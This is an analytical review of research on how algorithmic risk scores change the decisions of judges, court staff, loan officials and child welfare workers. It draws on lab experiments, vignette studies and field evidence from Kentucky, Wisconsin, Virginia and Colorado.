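The survey results Green and Chen report don't directly test their conclusion that participants did not seem to recognise how the scores had changed their decisions, though the conclusion may be right. The points question was about what officials should value, and someone can believe a loan officer should care most about equity and still reject nearly every risky applicant. The pretrial list also didn't suit the decision well. Deterrence and rehabilitation are usually reasons for punishing someone after a conviction, and no item covered getting the defendant back to court, which was part of what the tool predicted.

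The question about basing decisions on risk is more relevant, but the paper summarises it without giving the wording. People who had just read 30 percentages from a statistical tool might have taken "risk" to mean the tool's score. Some may have objected to a formula deciding who goes to jail without caring any less about missed hearings. This would explain why stated support fell by about the same amount in both settings even though decisions changed in different ways.

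Participants' priorities may actually have stayed the same. If they rejected roughly the riskiest fifth of applicants whatever the percentages were, they had no change in priorities to notice, and their answers to the points question were accurate.

Each decision-maker made 30 decisions and divided up the 100 points in the same session, so the existing data can be used to check whether people who gave more points to likelihood to pay also rejected more applicants. Green and Chen do not report this. If those people did not reject more applicants, the points are a poor measure of anyone's decision rule, with or without scores.

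### What the 2019 experiments found

According to the 2021 paper, participants in both 2019 experiments also failed to recognise the tool's influence, but the earlier results are more mixed than that.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen had participants estimate the risk of 25 defendants and then answer questions about how they had done. More confident participants tended to make less accurate estimates. Their ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had predicted outcomes for the defendants they saw, and their ratings of its fairness were unrelated to the gap between its false positive rates for Black and white defendants.

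But participants could generally tell how much the scores had influenced them. Green and Chen measured influence on a scale where 0 means that a person's estimates match those of people who saw no score, and 1 means that they match the score itself. The average was 0.61, and people who reported more influence had moved further towards the scores (P < 0.0001). This correlation across participants doesn't show whether they overstated or understated the influence. Still, it is evidence of some self-knowledge, and influence is closer to the subject of the 2021 claim than confidence or accuracy is.

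Many participants could also describe how they had used the scores. Of the 156 who did, 79 started from the score, 58 made their own judgement first and then took the score into account, 10 followed it completely and 9 ignored it. These are all ways of estimating risk. Participants in that experiment made no release decisions, so they had no reason to think about how much risk would justify detention.

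*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports the second experiment, which covered both pretrial release and loans and tested five ways of presenting scores. Green and Chen found no version in which more confident participants were more accurate, or in which participants could judge the tool's accuracy. This was true even in the version where participants learned the actual outcome after every prediction.

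Those failures are weak evidence about whether people understand their own reasoning. Outside that one version, participants never learned the outcomes, so they had almost nothing to judge accuracy by. Everyone within a setting also used the same tool, so its accuracy varied between participants only because they saw different cases. Anyone would struggle to detect such differences from 40 cases.

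Only 4.4% of participants in the pretrial setting said they had considered race. Yet when a plain score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its average influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. (Fogliato and colleagues later found no such gap.) Participants may still have answered honestly. Someone who reacts strongly to previous convictions could truthfully say that she ignored race and still raise her estimates more for Black defendants, who had more convictions on average, without noticing the pattern across cases.

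### What magistrates say they weigh

Researchers have also compared people's stated reasons with their decisions in working courts. In judgment analysis, a researcher collects many decisions by the same person, works out which facts best predict them, and compares those facts with the ones the person names. Dhami's doctoral thesis, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (2001), applied this method to English magistrates, who decide whether to grant bail when a court adjourns a case. Dhami and Ayton (2001) published a journal article on bail decisions under the same title.

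Under bail law, magistrates should consider a range of facts. Dhami found that a rule based on a single fact predicted their decisions better than either of two models that added several facts together. Under such a rule, a magistrate might hold anyone facing a certain kind of charge, whatever else was in the file. The deciding fact was legally relevant for some magistrates and "extra-legal" for others, but magistrates did not report extra-legal facts as influential. The results differed little with experience or between paid professionals and lay magistrates.

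The magistrates may not have known what was driving their decisions, or they may have known and preferred to give the lawful answer. Green and Chen's survey is less open to this doubt because anonymous online participants have less reason to hide their motives.

A researcher can also be wrong about what drove a decision. *On the complexity of traffic judges decisions* (2008) did not reproduce the simple rule's advantage. The rule fitted the decisions nearly as well as a method that weighed many facts, though it used only a fraction of them. When two such different rules fit almost equally well, the fit alone can't prove that a judge who claims to weigh everything is mistaken.

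Magistrates' confidence and decisions did not change together. Dhami found that bail information schemes, which gave courts extra information about defendants, made magistrates more confident without affecting their decisions. In the 2021 experiment, the scores changed decisions but not confidence.

Magistrates in one study were highly confident in their bail decisions but not always consistent. The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic* reported that Dhami gave more than 80 magistrates 27 invented cases, along with repeats of seven of them under different names. More than two-thirds decided at least one repeat differently. This may be less erratic than the headline suggests, because a magistrate who decides a repeated case the same way 85% of the time has only about a one-in-three chance of matching on all seven.

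### Why people might miss the change

That much inconsistency is enough to hide a change in someone's decision rule. When a typical participant perceived a 30% risk, the scores raised her chance of rejecting a loan applicant from 9% to 19%. She would still approve four out of five such applicants, and she might have rejected the fifth anyway. Across all levels of risk, the stricter rule in Green and Chen's simulation added about 2.5 rejections for every 30 applications. She would need to know how many people she would have rejected under her old rule to notice the extra rejections.

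Participants had no way of knowing how scores changed the weight they gave to risk, because each of them saw scores with every case or with none. This may be why the 2019 participants could judge a score's influence on their risk estimates better than the 2021 participants could judge its effect on how much risk they would accept. Someone who thinks a defendant's risk is about 30% and then reads 60% can notice that she is revising her estimate, but nothing on the screen shows her how much risk she would have accepted without the tool.

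A written rule would help people notice a change in how they weigh risk. If a loan officer had noted in advance that she would reject only applicants above a 40% chance of default, she could catch herself turning down someone at 30%. Green and Chen's participants made one decision at a time and had no such rule. Judges who worked for years before their court adopted a tool can look back on earlier decisions, but few are likely to have put a number on the risk they used to accept.

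The totals could also mislead an attentive loan officer. Participants rejected about as many applicants when they saw scores as when they didn't, so anyone keeping count would have seen nothing unusual. Their lower estimates of risk should have led to more approvals, and the fact that approvals didn't rise was the sign that they were applying a stricter rule. Someone who had mostly seen low percentages might even have felt that risk played little part in her decisions.

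In the pretrial setting, the overall detention rate fell slightly, so a participant worried about becoming harsher would have found that she was a little more lenient overall. To see that she was also detaining more of the high-risk defendants, she would have had to sort her decisions by perceived risk and compare them with decisions made without scores.

A tool may also change what people think the decision is about. Green and Chen raised this possibility in 2019, citing predictive policing systems that had led officers to change what they focused on while on patrol. If a default score makes a home-repair loan look mainly like a question of repayment, an official who turns down a risky applicant would feel she was doing her job properly and not notice that her priorities had changed. Neither of the 2019 experiments tested this.

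A judge who can't see a change in how she weighs risk would have to learn of it from someone else's statistics, and she might not accept them. Dhami and Belton (2017) note in *On getting inside the judge's mind* that people often dismiss research into judges' actual decision-making as irrelevant.

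## Experiments with law students and judges

Green and Chen's participants were members of the public, and nobody went to jail or lost a loan because of their answers. Other researchers have studied people with legal training using *vignettes*, short descriptions of invented cases. The two best-known experiments concern sentencing rather than pretrial release. A judge can sentence an offender to punish him for what he did as well as to guard against what he may do next, but blame officially plays no part in pretrial release decisions.

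### Starr's two jewellery thieves

In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, Starr (2014) suspected that a score would make judges care more about preventing new crimes, relative to other aims of punishment, and not just improve their estimates of risk. She asked 83 criminal law students to recommend sentences of 0 to 20 years for two men, Robert and William. Each was guilty of stealing jewellery worth $100,000 and had one earlier conviction, for underage drinking.

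Robert was a married, college-educated executive at a jewellery chain. He had taken pieces from its stores and replaced them with fakes because he was worried about paying for his daughters' education. William was 21, unemployed and alcoholic, and his parents had recently evicted him. He was looking for work in a shopping mall when he saw an open display case and grabbed what he could. Students could punish Robert more if they cared most about blame, since he had planned his thefts and deceived his customers, or William more if they cared most about future crime.

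All the students read these facts. About half also read each man's rating on a fictional risk assessment tool, which put Robert at "low risk" and William at "moderate-to-high risk".

| Who got the longer sentence | No score (43 students) | Score shown (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Robert | 17 | 8 |
| Neither | 13 | 9 |
| William | 13 | 23 |

With the scores, William's average sentence was about 0.8 years longer and Robert's about 0.9 years shorter. The gap between them changed by 20 months, about a third of the average sentence of five years. That change is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in Robert's sentence alone could be, because its standard error was 0.73 years.

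Starr concluded that the scores led at least some students to put more emphasis on risk. But suppose a student adds some years for blame and some for risk. If a score only made her add more years for the same risk, both men's sentences should go up. Robert's sentence would fall only if she lowered her estimate of his risk or changed her decision rule to give less weight to his planning and deceit. The students could have guessed from the facts that William was the riskier man, but they may not have known how strongly youth and unemployment predict new crimes.

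### The same risk information for a poor and an affluent defendant

*Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2019) reports a larger experiment with 340 American judges who had sentencing experience. Each judge read one vignette about a man guilty of a drug offence and sentenced him to probation, jail or prison. The researchers chose a borderline case in which the law allowed any of these sentences.

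The researchers varied two things in the vignette and assigned judges at random to one of the four combinations. The man was either relatively poor, a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, or relatively affluent, a computer technician with a degree. The vignette either left out risk assessment information or included the same information for both men, which put them at moderate to high risk. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary for practitioners, gives the probability of a jail or prison sentence in each group.

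| Defendant | No risk information | Risk information | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 |

Judges were about 14 percentage points less likely to incarcerate the poor man than the other man when they had no risk information, and about 17 points more likely when they had it. The average incarceration rate for the two men was about 53% either way, so the effect doesn't show up in the overall rate.

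If the judges divided evenly, each group had about 85 people, and each of the two changes is only about twice its standard error. The combined change of 30.5 points is nearly three times its standard error, so the evidence for the reversal is stronger than the evidence for either change alone. The reversal also held after the researchers took account of the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction. But they hadn't predicted it, having tentatively expected that judges would treat the two men differently and that risk information wouldn't change that difference.

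Skeem and colleagues think the reversal happened because poverty can count for or against a defendant at sentencing. Judges who are thinking about blame may see hardship as part of the reason a man turned to crime and be more lenient, while judges who are thinking about the future may see it as a sign that he will offend again. On this account, the risk information shifted judges' focus from blame to future risk. That shift would have helped the affluent man, because his wealth gave him little excuse for the crime but made his prospects look good.

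If they are right, the information changed what a fact about the defendant counted toward. That would be a change in the decision rule, but a different one from the two in Green and Chen's experiment, because their curves relate decisions to perceived risk and don't include blame.

The researchers also suggest that stereotypes may have led judges to read the same risk score as a much higher risk for the poor man, without changing the rule they applied. A judge might take "moderate to high" to mean 60% for the labourer and 35% for the technician, then apply her usual rule to both. The judges gave no estimates of risk, so the data fit both explanations.

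Poverty may not reduce blame for everyone, either. *Intersection of race and socio-economic status on criminal judgments*, by Gilbert, Guinn and Reppucci, reports two vignette experiments with 1,074 participants about a juvenile defendant. Participants blamed white juveniles more when they had high socio-economic status, but blamed Black juveniles less. If people judge adults the same way, poverty would reduce blame only for white defendants, and Black defendants would have no such leniency for a risk score to remove.

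Blame matters little in decisions about home-repair loans, but a low income can also count in two ways, as a sign of need or as a warning of default. A score for default risk might lead an official to treat low income mainly as a warning. Green and Chen's main regression can't show whether this happened, because it didn't include the applicants' details.

### Juvenile court judges and probation officers

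Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, surveyed 170 judges, nearly all American, and analysed the responses of 139 to a vignette about a teenager who had admitted a theft of less than $5,000. One version described a boy with a history of violence, truancy and drug use, and the other described a boy with a job, a commitment to school and remorse for the theft. Half of the vignettes added that a well-supported tool had rated him high or low risk, matching the description, while the other half mentioned no tool.

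| What judges recommended | No tool mentioned | Rating shown |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk boy: group home or custody | 48.8% | 56.0% |
| High-risk boy: intensive programme | 78.6% | 96.0% |
| Low-risk boy: group home or custody | 2.9% | 0% |
| Low-risk boy: intensive programme | 16.1% | 12.1% |

The rating added little to what judges could infer from the description, so it probably changed their estimates of risk less than a surprising score would. A large change in where judges placed the boy would therefore have been a stronger hint of a new decision rule than the changes in the sentencing experiments were. The change for the high-risk boy was small and not statistically significant, but with so few judges, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 30. That range includes the 15-point rise for the poor defendant in the sentencing experiment.

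The judges had answered questions about risk assessment tools before they read the vignette, so even the comparison group, who saw no rating, had just been thinking about risk. This made a priming effect harder to detect. Green and Chen had avoided asking decision-makers about risk for the same reason. Fewer than one in ten of the invited judges responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the tools.

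Judges appeared more willing to order an intensive programme for the high-risk boy when they saw a rating, although the difference in the rating's effect between the two boys just missed statistical significance (P = 0.062). Such a programme is both a help and a burden, so ordering one isn't clearly harsh. Judges who saw a rating also agreed more closely about what kind of programme he needed, much as scores seem to have reduced disagreement about risk among Green and Chen's participants. The rating did not significantly change judges' views on whether he deserved a harsher penalty or would become a lifelong criminal, so Jonnson and Viljoen found no sign that a "high risk" label adds to blame.

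Unlike these experiments, *What's Risk Got to Do With It* (McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2023) recorded a percentage estimate of risk alongside the decision. Its 309 participants worked in juvenile justice, 79% as probation officers and 15% as judges or magistrates. They read about a 15-year-old facing his first charge, with a risk label ranging from low to very high, and estimated the chance that he would commit another crime within a year. They then learned that he had tested positive for marijuana while on probation, and said how likely they would be to send him to a residential facility or recommend it.

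The average estimates were 17% for a low-risk label, 37% for moderate and 51% for high. Individual estimates varied widely, from 0% to 50% for the low-risk boy and from 0% to more than 80% for the high-risk boy. Each ten-point increase in a participant's estimate was associated with an increase of about two points in the stated chance of sending the boy away. After accounting for these estimates, the researchers detected no further effect of the label on that decision.

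This result suggests that a higher label changed decisions by changing perceived risk, as supporters of the tools would expect. But every participant saw a label and estimated the risk before deciding, so McPhee and colleagues could compare the effects of different labels but not the effect of seeing a label with that of seeing none. If seeing any label or having to estimate risk made people stricter, it would have done so across the whole sample, and comparing labels would not reveal it.

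### What one case per judge can support

Green and Chen object that neither of the two sentencing experiments could show whether people gave risk more weight or just estimated it differently, because both compared decisions made with and without risk information. The juvenile judge experiment has the same limitation.

With a single vignette, random assignment lets researchers conclude that the information changed the average decision on that case. They can't tell how decisions vary with risk, because that requires decisions at several levels of risk. Even if the judges in the sentencing experiment had kept exactly the same estimate of the poor man's risk, the 15-point rise could mean that they had become harsher at every level, or only towards people at moderate to high risk. Starr's students judged men at two levels of risk, and their decisions about the two moved in opposite directions,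 so risk seems to have had a stronger effect. But Robert and William also differed in age, motive, schooling and how they stole, so these two cases can't establish how the students' decisions varied with risk.

The 340 judges are a reasonable sample for learning how judges respond to this labourer and this technician, but the study used only one case, so it provides little evidence about how judges respond to burglars or low-risk defendants. Skeem and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They chose a drug case, where stereotypes about poverty may be strong, and expect a weaker effect in courtrooms, where judges read fuller files and meet the people involved. If each judge had decided 30 varied cases, as Green and Chen's participants did, the researchers would have had 10,200 decisions from which to estimate a curve.

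### Newer studies of court staff and loan officers

More recent vignette studies have mostly addressed other questions. *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* describes an experiment that compared two ways of presenting risk to 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Some saw a single probability of 30%, 40% or 50%, while others saw a range. *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making* covers structured guidelines, bail practices and whether the defendant has a lawyer. Only about twelve of its 146 participants (8.3%) were judges.

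Reuter, in a student research project, did vary whether court professionals saw a pretrial risk assessment at all. Seeing one had no significant effect on their confidence in their release decisions. This result agrees with the confidence ratings in the 2021 experiment and is weak evidence against the idea that scores change decisions by making people more confident.

*Pretrial risk assessment, release recommendations, and racial bias*, the study of 246 pretrial court workers that found no effect of wording, also compared responses to risk by race. Participants recommended conditions of release more often for high-risk than for low-risk white defendants, but not for Black defendants. Green and Chen fitted one curve to decisions about both groups. If professionals respond to risk differently depending on race, a score could change the two groups' detention rates in ways that a single curve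 would not show.

Experiments with loan officers have mostly measured the accuracy of their decisions. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, the registration of a 2025 experiment, lists whether each decision to approve or refuse a loan proved correct as its main outcome. In a similar experiment, 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors made more accurate approval decisions with a simplified AI signal than with a detailed risk score or no AI help. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's argument that showing less of a score can improve decisions. But accuracy can't show whether the officers gave less weight to an applicant's need.

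### Whether laypeople's behaviour predicts professionals'

Green and Chen accept that professionals differ from laypeople, but give two reasons to expect similar behaviour. Judges and financial professionals share many of the public's biases, and laypeople in earlier experiments responded to scores in ways that resemble what researchers have seen in working courts. The first reason is well supported. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list vignette experiments in which judges or jurors showed hindsight bias, neglected base rates, or shifted their judgement towards an initial number.

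That last bias, called anchoring, could make a score influence even a judge who distrusts the tool. But it would do so by changing her estimate of the risk, and many of the other shared biases also concern how people estimate or interpret facts. These biases give us less reason to expect a judge to change how much risk she accepts.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared the two groups directly in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* They gave the same detailed case to 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools, varying the relevant law and how sympathetic the parties were. The judges' decisions followed sympathy and not the law, while the students' showed the opposite pattern. The groups also differed in which documents they looked at and in the written reasons they gave. Starr's students may therefore be a poor guide to judges, even though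 they had legal training.

However, the behaviour of those 31 judges may not be typical. In a preregistered experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no effect of sympathy on the decisions and at best weak evidence that the law affected them. Results from a few dozen judges can differ between experiments, so the contrast with students may be smaller than it first appeared.

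In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2025) reviewed the wider research and concluded that laypeople mostly behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. Estimating a defendant's chance of missing court is not a legal task, but deciding whether that chance justifies jail is at least partly one, because the law presumes release. The results from laypeople are therefore least likely to hold for judges at this second stage, which is the one Green and Chen set out to study.

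Professionals also differ in their estimates of risk. When McPhee and colleagues asked about a typical moderate-risk youth, judges put the chance of another crime at 33% and probation staff at 38%. For a violent crime, the figures were 19% and 26%. Results from a sample of mostly probation officers may not hold for the judges they advise.

Professionals could respond more or less strongly to a risk score than laypeople do. Fear of blame could make an elected judge's decisions depend more on risk. But judges who have seen thousands of defendants may already disagree less about risk, so a score would have less disagreement to remove.

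Whether loan officers would also become stricter depends on why laypeople did. Without scores, Green and Chen's participants greatly overestimated defaults, a mistake that an experienced officer is unlikely to make. If participants kept rejecting the riskiest fifth of applicants while their estimates fell, an officer whose estimates stayed the same would show little change. If the score made participants care more about default, it would affect an experienced officer too. She would reject more applicants than before, because her estimates would not have fallen to offset the stricter rule.

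## Evidence from working courts, child welfare agencies and lenders

Court records don't include how risky a judge thought each defendant was, so when decisions change after a court adopts a tool, researchers usually can't tell whether judges have changed how they weigh risk or only how they perceive it. Kentucky is the best exception, because its judges could already learn defendants' risk levels when they began receiving new advice about those levels in June 2011.

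### Kentucky's advice against money bail

Before 8 June 2011, a court employee interviewed each newly arrested person, added up the points on the state's risk tool and telephoned a judge within 24 hours. The employee could tell the judge whether the total was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but did not have to. The judge set bail in a few minutes. From that date, the employee had to report the level. If it was low or moderate, the judge also heard a recommendation to release the defendant without money bail. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. Judges heard no recommendation in high-risk cases before or after the change.

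Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions that district judges made between March 2011 and June 2013, when the points table stayed the same. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. That could have changed the mix of defendants, so Albright left those offences out.

A *difference-in-differences* comparison uses high-risk defendants to estimate what would have happened without the new advice. If something else had made Kentucky's judges more lenient that summer, high-risk defendants should have benefited too. Relative to them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, an increase of about half from their starting rate of 31%.

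The rate of release without money bail rose at every risk score from 0 to 13. It rose from 60% to 74.8% among defendants who scored 0, and from 18% to 28.1% among those who scored 13. These increases multiplied the odds of such release by about 2.0 and 1.8. The loan curve in Green and Chen's experiment moved by a similar amount, but towards the harsh decision.

Albright's other comparison is limited to defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is hardly safer than someone with 14, but only the person with 13 got the recommendation. After the law took effect, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it.

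Judges also heard defendants just below that line described as "moderate" risk and those just above it as "high" risk, and about 60% of defendants just above the line had an earlier felony conviction, compared with about 40% just below it. Both differences existed before June 2011, and the gap in lenient decisions was already 6.5 percentage points during that earlier period. Subtracting that gap from the later one leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Among defendants who scored 14, judges released only 16% without money bail, so 6.2 percentage points is a rise of about 40%.

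Even that rise might come partly from the risk label. Before the law, court employees didn't have to mention the risk level, so some judges may not have heard it until June 2011. Albright estimated how often judges had already heard it by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that cutoff changed the rate of lenient decisions by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges react the same way whenever they hear the label, they were already hearing it in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9) before the law.

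In the other 20%, the law introduced the label and the recommendation together. Albright estimates that hearing "moderate" instead of "high" raises lenient decisions by 0 to 8.1 points, so the label accounts for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points (0.20 × 8.1). The recommendation accounts for the remaining 4.6 to 6.2 points, from which Albright estimates that it increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in these marginal cases.

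The lower end of that range is uncertain because the data from before the law cover less than three months and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 points was not statistically significant. If judges had been hearing the risk level in only half of cases, the recommendation's effect could be close to zero by the same calculation.

Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, a check that doesn't depend on the 80% figure. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in these cases, from 66%. A judge can see that such a person is low risk without the "low risk" label, so new information is a poor explanation for the increase.

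### What the Kentucky result says about incentives

If judges' estimates of risk stayed the same and their decisions became more lenient, they must have changed how they weighed the two possible mistakes. Albright attributes the change to shifted blame, but there are at least two other possible explanations. Having to give a reason makes it slightly harder to depart from the advice, even when departing is correct. Some judges may also have followed the legislature's wishes because they thought they should, whether or not anyone would have blamed them. Each of these explanations involves a change in the decision rule, and researchers can't distinguish between them using the bail records.

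The reason matters for predicting what would happen elsewhere. A percentage on a screen doesn't have the authority of a state legislature, and a judge who ignores it may not have to explain why. Albright's study also measures only the effect of adding advice to a score, not the effect of introducing the score itself, which Green and Chen tested.

Whether Kentucky's legislature was asking judges to set money bail more or less often depended on the cut-off score it chose. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched what judges were already doing. With a cut-off of 2, the legislature would have been asking them to set money bail more often.

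Advice has also made decisions harsher. Albright cites a 2024 study by David Hausman, who found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency removed recommendations to release people. The agency changed its predictions at the same time, so the advice may not explain the whole fall. Bushway, Owens and Piehl avoided that problem in a 2012 study of officials' arithmetic errors in applying sentencing guidelines. They found that errors in the recommended sentence affected the sentence the judge imposed.

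A large fall in money bail may produce a smaller fall in the number of people in jail, because some defendants can pay. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the Kentucky reform in 2018, examined the law's overall effects and did not isolate the effect of the recommendations. Later researchers count her study among those that found uneven or modest effects.

### A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

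*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of a modern risk assessment tool with a working judge. Clerks in Dane County calculated Public Safety Assessment scores for every case that came to a first hearing. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the judge a printout with the scores, a recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history, which were used to calculate the scores. Otherwise the judge decided without the printout. The trial ran for about 30 months, and the published analysis covers 1,891 cases from the first 12 months.

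| Judge's decision | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signed promise to return | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail of up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |

The two columns are almost identical, but they don't rule out an effect like the one in Green and Chen's experiment. With this many cases, the true change in release on a promise could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 3.5. Detention fell by only 2.4 points overall among Green and Chen's participants, even though their decision rule had clearly changed.

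A bigger trial could have the same problem. In a hypothetical court, 55% of defendants seem to pose a 20% risk and the other 45% seem to pose a 60% risk. Based on Green and Chen's fitted curves, showing scores would cut detention from 17.7% to 10.5% in the first group and raise it from 70.2% to 78.8% in the second. Total detention would stay at about 41%, so someone who checked only the total would conclude that the judges had ignored the tool.

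Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the tool's printout made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men who seemed risky. In the raw data, the share of women given cash bail fell from 21% to 16%, while the share of men rose from 26% to 28%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. If the pattern is real, the tool affected the judge's decision rule differently for men and women, which a single curve for all defendants would not show.

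The researchers used *principal stratification* to separate riskier people from safer ones. This method groups people by how they would behave under each decision the judge could make. For example, one person might miss court if released on a promise to return but turn up if he had paid cash bail. Nobody can observe the same person under both decisions, so the researchers have to estimate the groups. Those estimates could be wrong if the judge knew something important that was missing from the data. Imai and colleagues tested how much such missing information would matter.

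The method estimates how effects differ with a person's likely behaviour, but it doesn't show how risky the judge thought each person was. The same judge also decided cases with and without the printout. If the judge learned from the printouts, or started thinking more about risk because of them, that might have affected the judge's decisions in the other cases too, changing both columns of the table.

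Imai and colleagues also used the trial to calculate that the tool's recommendations were probably harsher than necessary unless the county considered a missed hearing or new crime very harmful. A judge who followed the recommendations more closely would therefore have given risk a weight, relative to liberty, that is hard to justify unless the county held that view.

### Reshuffled sentences in Virginia

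In the early 2000s, Virginia courts began using risk tools when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences, though judges still made the final decision. The state wanted to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people who scored just above and just below the state's risk-score cut-offs. Nonviolent offenders who narrowly qualified for a recommendation to avoid incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, but judges followed the recommendation less than half the time. Sex offenders who scored just high enough for a longer sentencing range were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison,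 and their sentences were 34% longer.

Despite these effects, introducing the tool left the overall incarceration rate and average sentence length for nonviolent offenders almost unchanged. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer sentences to people with high ones, and the changes cancelled out.

This resembles the steeper curve in Green and Chen's pretrial results, but it could have happened without any change in the decision rule. Suppose a tool puts one defendant's risk at 10% and another's at 50%. A judge who hasn't seen the scores distinguishes the two less well and estimates 25% and 35%. After seeing the scores, she accepts the tool's figures. The table applies the same rule to both sets of estimates, using the curve Green and Chen fitted for people who weren't shown scores.

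| | Perceived risk before | Chance of detention before | Perceived risk after | Chance of detention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk defendant | 25% | 22% | 10% | 11% |
| Higher-risk defendant | 35% | 35% | 50% | 56% |

Virginia's judges may have become more sensitive to risk, or they may just have learned which defendants were risky. In the second case, their decisions would follow the score much more closely than before, even though the link between their decisions and the risk they perceived had not changed. Court data can't be used to tell these explanations apart because they include the score but not the perceived risk.

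Judges' treatment of young defendants also shows how they weighed risk against other goals. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of new crimes, so young people get high risk scores. If judges had always followed the recommendations, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences would have become 53% longer by the same comparison. The actual increases were 4 percentage points and 12%. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy because they see young people as less to blame, and they evidently kept doing so even when the score was high.

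Stevenson and Doleac think that judges deciding bail share this reluctance to jail the young. If so, some of the decisions that Kleinberg and colleagues treated as prediction errors in their simulations may have been deliberate leniency, and we should expect less benefit from better estimates. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use it less over time.

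They also found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities across the state, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts where judges responded most to the tool. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient to a high-scoring white defendant than to a Black defendant with the same score.

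The state designed the sex offence tool to allow longer sentences for high scores, with no corresponding reduction for low scores. Yet incarceration rates and sentence lengths fell overall. Judges might have learned from the tool that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but it's hard to see how, because it only ranked offenders and gave no probabilities.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest instead that a low score gave judges political protection. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Many of the judges they interviewed said that a bad release has worse consequences for the judge than a needless detention, but the researchers didn't test the hypothesis directly. If it is right, a low score can protect judges even when nobody has recommended leniency, which would make this evidence more relevant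 than Kentucky's to scores given without a recommendation.

### Judges before an election

A judge's exposure to blame can change as an election approaches, while the tool and its advice stay the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the election, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

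An approaching election gives a judge no information about whether a particular defendant will come to court. The most natural explanation is that a bad release would hurt the judge more near an election, so she detained people at lower levels of risk. In earlier work that Albright cites, the same researchers found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, which fits this explanation.

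The election result doesn't show how much the tool contributed. Judges might get tougher on dangerous-looking defendants before an election with or without a score. To show that advice to detain made the difference, researchers would need to compare these judges with others who faced similar elections and had no tool. The result is good evidence that judges change their decision rules under public pressure, but weaker evidence that risk assessment tools create or increase that response.

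### Child welfare workers and the decision to investigate

Child welfare agencies face a similar trade-off. When a teacher or doctor reports suspected abuse, workers decide whether to investigate the family. They may leave a child in danger if they don't investigate, or put a family through an intrusive and stigmatising inquiry for no reason if they do. Several US counties give these workers a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether the agency will remove the child from home within two years.

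The largest body of transcripts comes from Douglas County, Colorado. Researchers recorded team meetings there during a year-long trial that began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 meetings that covered 207 reports. Some teams could see the score, but only after discussing the case and reaching an initial view.

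The score usually didn't change workers' decisions. They welcomed it when it matched their own judgment and argued that it was wrong when it didn't, most often by pointing out, correctly, that it relied on the family's history and left out the latest allegation. In one case they declined to investigate despite a score of 19, saying that the earlier concerns "are from the past" and that the agency had already looked into them. Across all the reports, the researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions.

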